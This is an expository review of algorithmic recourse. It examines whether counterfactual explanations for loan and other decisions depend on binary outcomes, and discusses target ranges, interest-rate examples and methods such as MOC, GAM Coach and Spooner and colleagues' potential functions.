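# Hidden assumptions in algorithmic recourse: binary outcomes, actionability and user preferences

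## What algorithmic recourse is and what it assumes

Algorithmic recourse is a set of changes that a person can make to get a better decision from a computer model. The person might be a loan applicant whom a bank has refused, or a job seeker whom a screening program has ranked too low for an interview. Researchers call this person the decision subject, and call the model's inputs, such as income, debt or length of employment, its features. Recourse usually reaches the decision subject as a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the features would have to differ for the model to give a different, specified output. A typical example is "Had you earned $5,000 more, the bank would have approved your loan."

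Algorithmic recourse took its present form between 2017 and 2019. It began as an answer to a legal question in Europe, and computer scientists soon formulated it as an optimisation problem.

### From explanation to recourse

In 2017 legal scholars were arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Part of the difficulty was that a neural network can have millions of parameters, and nobody had a good way to explain their workings to a layperson. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining decisions without describing the model. For example, a bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

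Many such statements are true of any one refusal, so Wachter and colleagues needed a rule for choosing among them. They borrowed the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy. Under this rule, the explanation should describe the smallest change to the facts that would have produced the desired outcome. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time. Only the last of these purposes is recourse. They described it as "limited 'advice'" and warned that linked changes, such as a raise that comes with a new career, could undermine it.

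To find the closest world, they search for the changed features x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's actual features, x′ for the changed features, f(x′) for the model's output on the changed features, and y′ for the output the person wants. The first term grows as f(x′) gets further from y′. The second term, d, is the distance between x and x′. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts, and the search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

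The advice depends heavily on d, as Wachter and colleagues' first test showed. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would bring a given student up to the average prediction. One student had an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3. With straight-line distance, and race restricted to its two real values, the answer was to raise the exam score to 31.2 and the grade average to 4.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in them added little to the distance. When Wachter and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, the answer for the same student and model was to raise the exam score to 33.0 and leave the grade average unchanged.

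The target in this test was a number on a scale, and the second test also used one, a diabetes risk score of 0.5. The original formula therefore works without a yes/no decision, even though the leading example was a loan that a bank grants or refuses.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) made the practical purpose the main one. They defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features, meaning features the person can change. (Later writers also use the word for the changes themselves.) They objected that the earlier method could recommend changes to something immutable, such as age. It also could not establish that someone had no recourse, because when a search failed, a better one might have succeeded.

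Their remedy was to state in advance which changes are possible. Applicants cannot change their age at will, can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and must hold a whole number of credit cards. A solver then looks for the easiest permitted change that turns a refusal into an approval, or proves that none exists. The output is a list of options that they call a flipset. In their invented example, an applicant can cut the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

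Ustun and colleagues then used the method to audit models trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers. The models differed only in the strength of a penalty that removes features, which barely affected prediction error but changed recourse a lot. Under a weak penalty, everyone had recourse, and the median person had to shift a feature by at least 20 percentiles. Under a strong penalty, that figure rose to 39, and some people had no recourse at all. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a customer had *ever* defaulted, which later conduct can't change. A lender could replace it with a record of recent defaults.

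### The standard problem

With the notation trimmed, most later work solves the problem that Ustun and colleagues posed:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1

As before, x is the decision subject's current features and x′ is a candidate set of changed ones. The model h, which the method treats as fixed, returns 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one. The condition h(x′) = 1 means that the target set, the outputs that count as success, contains only "approved". A recommendation that meets this condition is valid. The cost function, cost(x, x′), represents the effort of getting from x to x′. Hard limits further restrict which x′ the search may consider.

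Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $45,000, and anyone who earns at least $40,000 and owes at most $10,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $18,000 meets neither condition, so the lender refuses. The cost function counts a $5,000 increase in income or a $4,000 reduction in debt as one unit, and adds up the units.

| Change | Income | Debt | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
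| None | $40,000 | $18,000 | 0 | Refused |
| $5,000 more income | $45,000 | $18,000 | 1 | Approved |
| $8,000 less debt | $40,000 | $10,000 | 2 | Approved |
| $2,500 more income and $4,000 less debt | $42,500 | $14,000 | 1.5 | Refused |

The standard method recommends earning $5,000 more because that is the change that secures approval with the least effort. Paying off $8,000 of debt would also secure approval but would take twice the effort. Making half of each change would take more effort than the raise alone and would not secure approval.

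*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) traces one common way of calculating cost to Wachter and colleagues, who divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then sum the results. The median absolute deviation is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. If it were $5,000 for income and $4,000 for debt among the lender's past applicants, the formula would give exactly the costs in the table. Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles instead, so a change costs more the more people it takes the applicant past. By default, a one-percentile move costs the same in every feature, which they acknowledge assumes that all features are equally difficult to change.

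Karimi and colleagues also caution against equating distance with effort. Distance is usually the same in both directions, but saving $500 takes more effort than spending it.

The field still works this way. In *From Search To Sampling* (2025), the model gives a probability of the good outcome, anyone below 0.5 needs recourse, and anything above 0.5 is a success. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods and scored each on how often it reached a "desired class label". They converted the house prices in Boston Housing, one of their four main datasets, into two classes. Their results also show how much the "cheapest" change depends on the formula. On credit data with a linear model, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed nearly eight features on average, with a distance of 0.128, while another method changed a single feature, with a distance of 0.331.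 A person who has to carry out the advice might well prefer to change the single feature.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a doctoral thesis from October 2026, still introduces algorithmic recourse with an example in which a binary classifier rejects a homeowner's loan application. According to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), most existing methods focus on binary classification, although many real decisions, such as credit ratings, have more than two classes.

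### Four assumptions

The neatness of the applicant's answer comes from what the problem leaves out. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that the usefulness of such advice rests on four assumptions, which people easily overlook and rarely justify:

1. A change in a feature corresponds to an action in the world. "Earn $5,000 more" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another employer, and the action may move other features as well, as a job change resets length of employment.
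2. The training data can put all features on one scale. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, and neither figure measures what the change demands of the applicant.
3. Other parts of the person's life do not matter. Staying in a job to lengthen an employment record is bad advice for someone who needs the health insurance that a new job offers, while a higher income brings benefits well beyond the loan.
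4. The model is stable, monotonic and binary. The lender does not retrain it before the person reapplies, moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse, and the only possible outcomes are yes and no.

The second assumption matters in the applicant's case because a change of units alone can change the recommendation. Suppose one unit of debt were $10,000 instead of $4,000, with the approval rule and the applicant's circumstances unchanged. Paying off $8,000 would then count as 0.8 units, less than the raise, so the method would recommend paying off the debt instead.

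Monotonicity holds in this example, because more income or less debt never turns an approval into a refusal. Real models may not be monotonic. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their current job and marks down those with five or more. An applicant whom the lender advises to stay in their job longer could stay too long and end up no better off.

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. A lender can test its own model for monotonicity, and it knows how many outcomes it offers. It cannot learn from the model how hard it would be for a particular applicant to get a raise, or what else in her life depends on her job. Barocas and colleagues used constructed cases like these to show that each assumption can fail. They did not measure how often that happens or how much it hurts people, and they called for studies of what decision subjects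 do with the explanations they receive.

### Principal reasons

Their criticism also applies to a much older kind of explanation. Since the 1970s, US credit law has required lenders to explain refusals. A lender must give the applicant the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, gives the official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

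A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. Lenders can instead find the principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with an average. One method the CFPB accepts compares the applicant on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average for all applicants.

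The two approaches can emphasize different factors and both be accurate. Suppose that people who only just passed earned $44,000 and owed $10,000 on average. On the cost scale above, the applicant falls short by 0.8 of a unit on income and by 2 units on debt. Her list of principal reasons would put debt first, while the counterfactual explanation would include only an increase in income.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish principal reasons from counterfactual explanations by their aims. Principal reasons justify a decision to the applicant, who deserves to know what counted against her even if she cannot change it, while counterfactual explanations guide her next attempt. But a method that looks for the easiest change may leave out an immutable characteristic, even race, that largely determined the decision. An applicant who receives only this guidance could wrongly believe that the result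 was within her control.

Researchers disagree about which assumptions are harmful and what should replace them. Karimi and colleagues regard the yes/no outcome as a harmless simplification, since the target in the same problem can be a chosen class or a range of numbers instead of "approved". An opposing view is that choosing the target is the hard part, because a borrower may want the loan only below a certain interest rate. Researchers who work with causal models would recommend actions, taking their side effects into account, instead of changes to features. Another proposal is to ask each person which changes are impossible for them and which are only difficult. The proposal furthest from the standard problem is to help people understand the model and let them make their own plans.

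## The case that binary outcomes are a harmless simplification

The model's decision appears in only one place in the standard problem, the condition h(x′) = 1. The cost function, the hard limits and the search for the lowest-cost change don't depend on how many outcomes there are. This is why Karimi and colleagues can call the extension to other kinds of decision "straightforward". If the model sorts people into several classes, the condition becomes h(x′) = k, where k is the class the person wants. If the model predicts a number, the condition becomes h(x′) ∈ [a, b], so the prediction must fall between a and b.

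### Why a limit is enough

Suppose a borrower wants an interest rate of at most 10%, and a model h predicts the rate. We can define a second model, g, that returns 1 when h(x′) is at most 10% and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary binary classifier, and building it from h takes one line of code. A change meets the borrower's limit exactly when g returns 1, and it takes the same effort whichever model we use. So the change that turns g from 0 to 1 with the least effort is also the one that brings the rate down to 10% with the least effort. The same method works when h predicts classes, if g returns 1 for every class the person would accept.

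Many binary classifiers are based on a numerical score. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) start from a score between 0 and 1 and call the outcome favourable when the score reaches a threshold τ. "Approved" then means "a score between τ and 1". On this view, researchers who worked on loan approvals were already solving the recourse problem for ranges of scores.

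With a linear model, even the solution carries over. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) deals with candidates who win selection if a weighted sum of their features reaches a cutoff. Let Δ be the gap between a candidate's score and the cutoff, and let w be the weights on the features that the candidate can change. If the cost of a change is half its squared length, the cheapest successful change costs

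Δ² / (2‖w‖²)

The cutoff affects this cost only through the gap Δ. If a linear model predicts interest rates, Δ can also be the gap between a borrower's current rate and 10%. The formula still holds, so doubling the size of the rate cut quadruples the cost.

Many definitions, including the one Karimi and colleagues start from, require only that the model's output change, written h(x′) ≠ h(x). This shortcut works for a refused applicant when the only other outcome is approval, but it fails when there are more outcomes, because a different result can be worse. In *ComplAI*, De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022) extended a classification method to numerical predictions by accepting any prediction outside a band around the current one. If the model values a house at $10,000 and the band is $1,000 either way, prices below $9,000 and above $11,000 both qualify, although a seller would want only the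 higher ones.

"Different" can also mislead with two outcomes, if the person already has the better one. In another of their examples, a model predicts whether a 50-year-old will pay a high or a low insurance premium. In the counterfactual, he is two years older, has a body mass index of 36.8 instead of 25.4, and pays the high premium. That may help him understand the model, but nobody would follow it as advice. De and colleagues note that users can restrict the search for numerical predictions to higher or lower values, which solves the problem. The swap is therefore easy as long as the condition specifies which direction is better.

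### Measuring the distance to a range

A yes/no condition gives a search little guidance, because a near miss and a wild miss both return 0. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, use a loss that keeps this information. Their method, MOC, takes a set of desired outputs Y′, which can be a single value or an interval, and scores each candidate x′ as follows:

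- If the prediction f(x′) lies in Y′, the loss is 0.
- Otherwise, the loss is the distance from f(x′) to the nearest value in Y′.

For the borrower with a 10% limit, a predicted rate of 12% has a loss of 2 points, and a rate of 10.5% has a loss of half a point. A rate of 10% or lower has no loss. Wachter and colleagues' formula handles this case less well because it squares the distance to a single target. With a target of 10%, it would penalise a rate of 8% as much as a rate of 12%.

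MOC minimises this loss together with three other quantities: the distance from the person's current features, the number of features changed, and the distance to the nearest real case in the data. Minimising the last discourages implausible combinations of features. The search is evolutionary, so it keeps a population of candidates, mixes and mutates them, and retains the better ones. MOC returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on one quantity while at least matching it on the rest, rather than adding the four quantities into one score.

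Dandl and colleagues demonstrated the method on a credit decision, using a range of probabilities as the target. They trained a model on 521 German credit records and applied it to an applicant left out of the training data, a 22-year-old woman who wanted a 48-month loan. The model estimated her probability of being a good risk at 0.41. They set the target range Y′ to [0.5, 1], so her starting loss was 0.09. MOC found 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the range. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them also reduced the amount.

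The other 54 fell short of 0.5, even though the search penalised such candidates. Those 54 are useless if the bank only approves or refuses loans, but they might be useful if it sets an interest rate, since a borrower who hoped for 10% could well accept 10.2%.

The demonstration involved a binary decision, but later software applies the idea to numerical predictions. In *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) describe an R package that includes MOC and two methods that other researchers had designed for classification, WhatIf and NICE. MOC needed no adaptation for regression, the prediction of a number. WhatIf originally returned the most similar case in the data with a different predicted class, and the package's version returns the most similar case whose prediction falls in the desired interval. NICE, the method that De and colleagues extended, starts from a similar case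 with the desired outcome and copies its feature values into the original case one at a time. The package generalises NICE to regression and to classification with more than two classes.

These changes are small, which supports the word "straightforward", but the same paper reports that most Python libraries for counterfactual explanations still handle only classification.

### Turning the limit into a linear constraint

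Some methods prove that no easier plan exists than the one they return. *GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for one useful family of models, generalized additive models, this guarantee still holds when the outcome is a number.

GAM Coach works with generalised additive models. Such a model looks up a separate contribution for each feature and adds the contributions to a constant:

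S(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Wang and colleagues use a version that divides each feature into bins, such as income bands, and stores one contribution per bin. It can also add contributions for pairs of features. In a yes/no task, the model approves when S(x) is at least 0. In a regression task, S(x) is the prediction, such as an interest rate.

Leaving the pairs aside, moving a feature into another bin changes the total by a fixed amount, which Wang and colleagues call a gain. Each move also has a cost. Choosing a plan therefore resembles packing a bag: select at most one move per feature, keep the total cost as low as possible, and make sure the gains add up to enough. Computer scientists call this an integer linear program, and standard solvers can find its best solution. Only the meaning of "enough" depends on the type of outcome:

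| Goal | Condition on the total gain |
|---|---|
| Turn a refusal into an approval | at least −S(x) |
| Raise a predicted number by at least δ | at least δ |
| Lower a predicted number by at least δ | at most −δ |

In the first row, S(x) is negative for a refused applicant, so −S(x) is the shortfall. Wang and colleagues illustrate the second row with an interest rate that rises by at least δ, although a borrower would want it to fall. Requiring a lower rate reverses the sign and the inequality, as in the third row. A target range needs two such conditions, one for each end. All these conditions are linear, so the solver's guarantee still holds.

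The swap shouldn't slow the solver much either, because it leaves the number of possible moves unchanged. On a dataset with 120 features, GAM Coach took between half a second and three seconds to produce a plan in a web browser. However, the three models Wang and colleagues used to compare GAM Coach with two other methods all made yes/no predictions, as did the model in their user study. They give a derivation for regression but no test results.

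An example shows what the program does. Suppose a model quotes a borrower 13%, and she could make three changes. Shortening the term lowers the rate by 2 points at a cost of 1. Cutting debt lowers it by 3 points at a cost of 2, and raising income lowers it by 1.5 points at a cost of 1.5. The effects add up. Let t, d and i equal 1 if she makes the change to term, debt or income, and 0 if she doesn't. The program is then:

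minimise t + 2d + 1.5i subject to −2t − 3d − 1.5i ≤ −δ

There are only eight possible plans, so a table can replace the solver. The last three columns show whether each plan meets a limit of 11%, 10% or 8.5%, which requires a cut of at least 2, 3 or 4.5 points respectively.

| Plan | Cost | New rate | 11% or less | 10% or less | 8.5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 13% | No | No | No |
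| Term | 1 | 11% | Yes | No | No |
| Income | 1.5 | 11.5% | No | No | No |
| Debt | 2 | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Term and income | 2.5 | 9.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Term and debt | 3 | 8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debt and income | 3.5 | 8.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 4.5 | 6.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows are ordered from the easiest change to the hardest, so the answer for each limit is the first "Yes" in its column. For 11% she should shorten the term, for 10% she should cut her debt, and for 8.5% she should do both. Each column is a complete, standard yes/no problem. A method could solve all three without any data on interest rates, even though a small shift in the limit can change the whole plan.

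The additive effects make the arithmetic easier, but the argument doesn't need them. If a shorter term helped less once her debt had fallen, some of the rates would change, but she would read the table in the same way. The problem could become harder to solve, however. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the prediction may be non-linear or non-monotone, which limits the methods that can handle it. Yes/no decisions already have this difficulty, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to numerical ones.

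### More than two classes

The additive model extends to classes almost as easily. It computes a separate total for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. To reach a given class, a plan must raise that class's total above each of the others. With ten credit grades, that means nine linear conditions.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*. Its models infer each new case's outcome from a few dozen labelled examples supplied with it, without training on the task in advance. The search for recourse tries small groups of features and gradually concentrates on the features that seem to help. The only feedback it gets is whether a candidate has reached the target class, "regardless of whether the underlying task is binary or multi-class", so it uses the model g from the interest-rate example.

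The experiment included two datasets with more than two classes. Corporate Rating contains 2,029 credit ratings of companies, which the researchers grouped into three classes because some ratings were rare. Student Performance contains 2,392 records of high school students with grades from A to F. The targets were the best rating class and grade A. In the results below, validity is the share of cases in which the recommended change reached the target. Cost is the sum of the changes in numerical features, measured in standard deviations, plus 1 for each change of category.

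| Model | Ratings: validity | Ratings: cost | Grades: validity | Grades: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.98 | 4.79 | 1.00 | 3.63 |
| TabICL | 0.99 | 5.79 | 1.00 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.94 | 3.54 | 0.55 | 3.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 3.55 | 0.42 | 3.18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 3.01 | 0.45 | 3.18 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 3.15 | 0.43 | 3.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 4.87 | 0.84 | 4.59 |

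TabPFN and TabICL, which specialise in tabular data, did about as well as possible. The general language models did worse, especially on grades, where the four small open models reached the target only about half the time, compared with scores of 0.79 to 1.00 on three binary datasets. GPT-4o's results were no worse than its lowest binary score, 0.71.

The researchers attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of inferring reliable boundaries between several classes from few examples. If they are right, the results reflect a limit of the models and don't count against the swapped condition. The near-perfect scores of the specialised models on the same tasks fit this explanation. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and the open general models have at most eight billion parameters, so the general models' failures are weak evidence about current systems.

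Validity also varied with which of the three rating classes the researchers targeted. It ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 for TabPFN and from 0.58 to 0.91 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Reaching one class among several may also take more searching. With TabPFN, the search needed 27 queries per person on a binary credit dataset and 112 on Corporate Rating, out of a maximum of 150. The increase could come partly from the number of features, which was 14 in the first dataset and 30 in the second. If a model reports a probability for each class, those probabilities could guide the search, much as the distance to a range guides MOC. Karimi and colleagues suggest something similar, based on the gap between the two most probable classes.

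But high validity doesn't make the advice good. A student's grade is predicted partly from their grade point average, which the search could change, so a plan that says "raise your average" would count as a success. The test also counted any grade below an A as a failure, even if the plan took a student from F to B. Accepting either A or B would fix that within the same framework, since the target set can contain two classes.

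### How much recent work is still binary

At least six works from 2026 define the recourse problem as having two outcomes, including the papers on recourse distributions and on competing candidates described above. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), which looks for changes that succeed under several competing models, converts each model's probability into a label of 0 or 1. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) assumes a decision system that is "fixed, and binary", and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* defines a counterfactual as a case with a different binary prediction. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) assigns one action to each group of people and counts the members for whom that action fails to produce a positive classification.

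Six examples show that the practice persists, but not how common it is. MOC was built to handle target ranges, yet *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) explains its loss in binary form, using a target range of 0.5 to 1, where a predicted probability of 0.35 gives a loss of 0.15.

Researchers who consider binary outcomes harmless explain that having only two outcomes shortens the formulas. *CountARFactuals* (2024) notes that its framework generalises to several classes, which it leaves out only to keep the notation simple. This seems fair for most of the six. A group's action can fail to bring the rate below 10% just as it can fail to win approval, and counting the failures works the same way.

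The swap takes more work in the method of Sabu and colleagues, which first learns the distribution of people with favourable outcomes, then shifts it towards the individual who needs recourse. If "favourable" meant a rate of 10% or less, the lender would have to learn the distribution from people with such rates, and probably learn another for a borrower who wanted 8%. This would take more computation, and data might be scarce at the lowest rates, but these difficulties give little reason to think the problem is different in kind.

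All of this assumes that someone has supplied the target. Karimi and colleagues' formula contains a and b but no rule for choosing them. MOC starts from a set of desired outputs, and GAM Coach requires a range "provided by the end user". In the test with ratings and grades, the researchers picked the target class themselves. When a bank only approves or refuses applications, the target is obvious because a refused applicant wants approval. When a model predicts interest rates, there is no obvious target. The borrower in the example can learn from the model which plans lead to 11%, 10% or 8.5%, but not which rate she should aim for.

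## The case that choosing the target outcome is the hard part

Barocas and colleagues imagine a financially careful borrower who will take a loan only at a low interest rate. Her lender tells her that she could qualify by earning more, but doesn't mention her debts. Earning more would indeed qualify her, but for a loan with a high rate, which she would turn down. She still doesn't know how to get a loan she would accept, and she may conclude that the high rate is the only one available.

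Adding interest rates to the first example puts its applicant in this borrower's position. She earns $40,000 and owes $18,000, and she would be approved with either $5,000 more income or $8,000 less debt. Suppose the lender charges 9% to borrowers who owe at most $10,000 and 18% to everyone else, and she wants to borrow $10,000 for three years, repaid in equal monthly instalments.

| Plan | Effort | Rate | Interest over three years |
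|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income | 1 | 18% | $3,015 |
| $8,000 less debt | 2 | 9% | $1,448 |
| Both | 3 | 9% | $1,448 |

The standard method still recommends the raise, although the 9% loan she wants requires only the debt repayment. If she gets the raise, sees the 18% offer and only then starts on her debt, she uses three units of effort to get a loan that required two, though the raise may be welcome for other reasons.

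Her effort goes to waste because the two plans have nothing in common. If the changes that earn an 18% loan also moved her toward a 9% loan, the yes/no advice would be a sensible first step. This is guaranteed with a linear model, no limits on the features, and effort measured as half the squared length of the change. The plan that takes the least effort then changes the features in the same proportions whatever the target rate. A rate cut twice as large takes twice the change, so a borrower who knows the plan for one rate can work out the rest. This can fail when the model has steps or interactions, or when the lender approves by one rule and sets prices by another. Barocas and colleagues say only that there "may be no way to extrapolate" from one plan to the other. How often this happens will differ between lenders.

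A yes/no target also leaves out everyone the lender has already approved. A borrower paying 18% interest needs no change to be approved, so the standard method has no recommendation for her. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) addresses such cases by maximising a person's gain instead of minimising their effort, but someone has to define by hand what counts as a gain for each individual.

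### Setting a threshold

*Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) addresses the more basic question of what it means for an output to change. A classifier's answer changes only when a person crosses a boundary, so any change is meaningful, but a regression model's output can move with the slightest change in a feature. If a lender's model lowers the rate a little for every dollar of debt repaid, the nearest counterfactual is something like "had you owed $1 less, your rate would have been 17.999%", which is true but useless. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, also finds counterfactuals less straightforward in regression because there is "no natural class boundary to cross".

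The obvious repair is to demand a change of some minimum size ε. With q for the person's current features, a candidate x then counts only if

|f(x) − f(q)| ≥ ε

Spooner and colleagues call this repair brittle, because a slightly larger ε can greatly change the recommendation. Suppose a lender's model quotes 13% to someone who owes $18,000. The rate falls steadily to 11% as the debt falls to $14,000, then stays there until the debt reaches $6,000, where it drops to 10.8%. The cheapest plan is to repay $4,000 if ε is 2 points, but $12,000 if ε is 2.2 points. Spooner and colleagues consider the larger threshold arguably the worse one in such a case, because it leads so far from the person's current situation, but they see no way of knowing this in advance.

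How much this matters depends on whether anyone has a reason for the chosen ε. If another lender has already offered the borrower 10.9%, she has a reason to want 10.8%, and getting it takes $12,000. She would want to know about the jump in this lender's model. But if a programmer chose 2.2 because it looked reasonable, the borrower repays an extra $8,000 for a fifth of a point she never asked for.

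### Scoring every outcome instead

Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with a score for every possible output, which they call a potential. The search then looks for features whose output scores highest. They recommend a family of curves built from the formula

ρ(y) = z² exp(−z²), with z = (y − f(q)) / w

Here y is a possible output, f(q) is the current one, and w is a width that the user sets. For a borrower, only reductions should count, so z is the size of the rate cut divided by w. With no cut, z and the score are both 0, so trivial changes no longer score highest. The score rises to a maximum of about 0.37 when z is 1, then falls towards 0. Spooner and colleagues wanted this "sweet spot" so that explanations would be neither too near the person's current situation nor too far from it.

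With w set to 3 points, three possible cuts score as follows:

| Rate cut | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 points | 1 | 0.37 |
| 6 points | 2 | 0.07 |

Any borrower would rank the 6-point cut first if the effort were the same. The formula ranks it last, below a cut of a single point, however little effort it takes, because the score depends only on the model's output. The formula uses a large change in output as a proxy for a large demand on the person, and the proxy fails when an easy change brings a large cut. The curve therefore has the wrong shape for advising borrowers. Inspecting a model is one of the other uses that Spooner and colleagues have in mind, and someone doing that may well learn more from a moderate change than from an extreme one.

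A different curve would avoid this. Their definition allows almost any smooth function that the person's current output doesn't already maximise, so the negative of the interest rate would qualify, and every cut would count as an improvement. But a search using that score would aim for the lowest possible rate regardless of effort, so it would still need a rule for when a further cut stops being worth it.

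Choosing w is largely the same as choosing a threshold, because the score peaks at a cut of exactly w points. In the example with the 13% quote, raising w from 2 to 2.2 moves the best output from 11% to 10.8%, and the repayment jumps from $4,000 to $12,000 as before. Unlike a strict threshold, the score also measures how close a miss is. With w at 2.2, the 2-point cut still scores 0.362 against a maximum of 0.368. Spooner and colleagues' framework can accept any output that scores within a chosen fraction of the best, so a tolerance of 2% would keep the $4,000 plan, which a strict threshold discards. This makes the method less brittle but adds another number to choose.

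Their own experiments began from chosen targets. In the first, they took people under 30 to whom a model gave at least a 90% chance of a high income, asked what would bring that chance down to 50%, and set w to the difference. In the second, they asked what would make a New York taxi trip take longer by a fixed percentage. These are the results for a trip of 0.41 km by one passenger at ten on a Monday morning, when the search could change at most three features:

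| Target | Change in distance | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | −0.31 km | None | +10.1% |
| +20% | +1.18 km | A day later, an hour earlier | +19.9% |
| +50% | +2.45 km | A day later, an hour earlier | +50.0% |
| +100% | +3.67 km | Two days later, two more passengers | +56.7% |

Between the first row and the second, the recommendation changes from a shorter trip to a longer one. Spooner and colleagues find the first row unintuitive and suggest traffic or location as possible causes. This is a single taxi ride, and a quirk of the model may explain the result. Still, the model was trained on real data, and its plan for a modest target is the opposite of its plan for an ambitious one. An exhaustive search confirmed that no permitted change could reach the target in the last row. The score helped here because the method returned the best change it could find instead of nothing.

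Like MOC and GAM Coach, several other methods leave someone else to choose the target. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, interprets the weight λ in Wachter and colleagues' formula as a tolerance for falling short of the target, but the target remains an input. *CounterNet* (2021), a neural network that produces predictions and counterfactuals together, assumes a desired outcome for every case. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, treat the upper limit for an insurance customer "as exogenous", meaning it comes from outside the method.

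Spooner and colleagues also prove that, once somebody has set a target, deciding whether any combination of features reaches it under a given model is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly by running the model on it, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly for every model, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The theorem covers approvals as well as interest rates, so it gives no reason to think that numerical outcomes are harder. It does help explain why methods for arbitrary models seldom come with guarantees. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes the existing methods as "mostly heuristics".

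### Weighing the outcome against the effort

A more direct approach is to ask what each outcome is worth to the person, and to recommend the change that maximises

v(f(x′)) − c(x, x′)

where v is the value of the outcome and c is the cost of the change. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, write down the yes/no version of this formula, in which approval is worth a fixed amount l. Every plan that leads to approval brings the same l, so the plan with the highest net value is simply the one with the lowest cost. The size of l matters only if even the cheapest plan costs more than the loan is worth, and they assume that it doesn't. This explains how the standard problem can get by without asking what people want. When the outcome is an interest rate, v differs from plan to plan and no longer drops out.

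The applicant's two plans show how much can depend on it. Suppose that having $10,000 for three years is worth a certain sum to her before she pays any interest, and that she also puts a dollar value on a unit of effort. The net value of the 18% plan is the worth of the loan, minus $3,015 in interest, minus one unit of effort. For the 9% plan, she subtracts $1,448 and two units. Four applicants with identical incomes and debts could then reach three different conclusions:

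| Worth of the loan | One unit of effort | Net value at 18% | Net value at 9% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $500 | $2,485 | $3,552 | 9% loan |
| $6,000 | $2,000 | $985 | $552 | 18% loan |
| $2,500 | $500 | −$1,015 | $52 | 9% loan |
| $2,500 | $2,000 | −$2,515 | −$2,948 | No loan |

Barocas and colleagues describe the borrower in the third row. At 18%, the interest alone exceeds what the loan is worth to her, so she would refuse it even if approval took no effort. The applicant in the last row should change nothing. The standard method would recommend getting a raise to all four applicants, which is the best advice for only one.

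In simple cases this approach turns the target into a result of the calculation. Suppose that the model is linear and that a cut of Δ points costs Δ²/(2k), where k is larger the more strongly the model responds to features the person can change. If each point is worth v to her, she should maximise

vΔ − Δ²/(2k)

The best cut is Δ = vk, which can be found without specifying a target rate at the start. Someone who values a point twice as much should aim for twice the cut.

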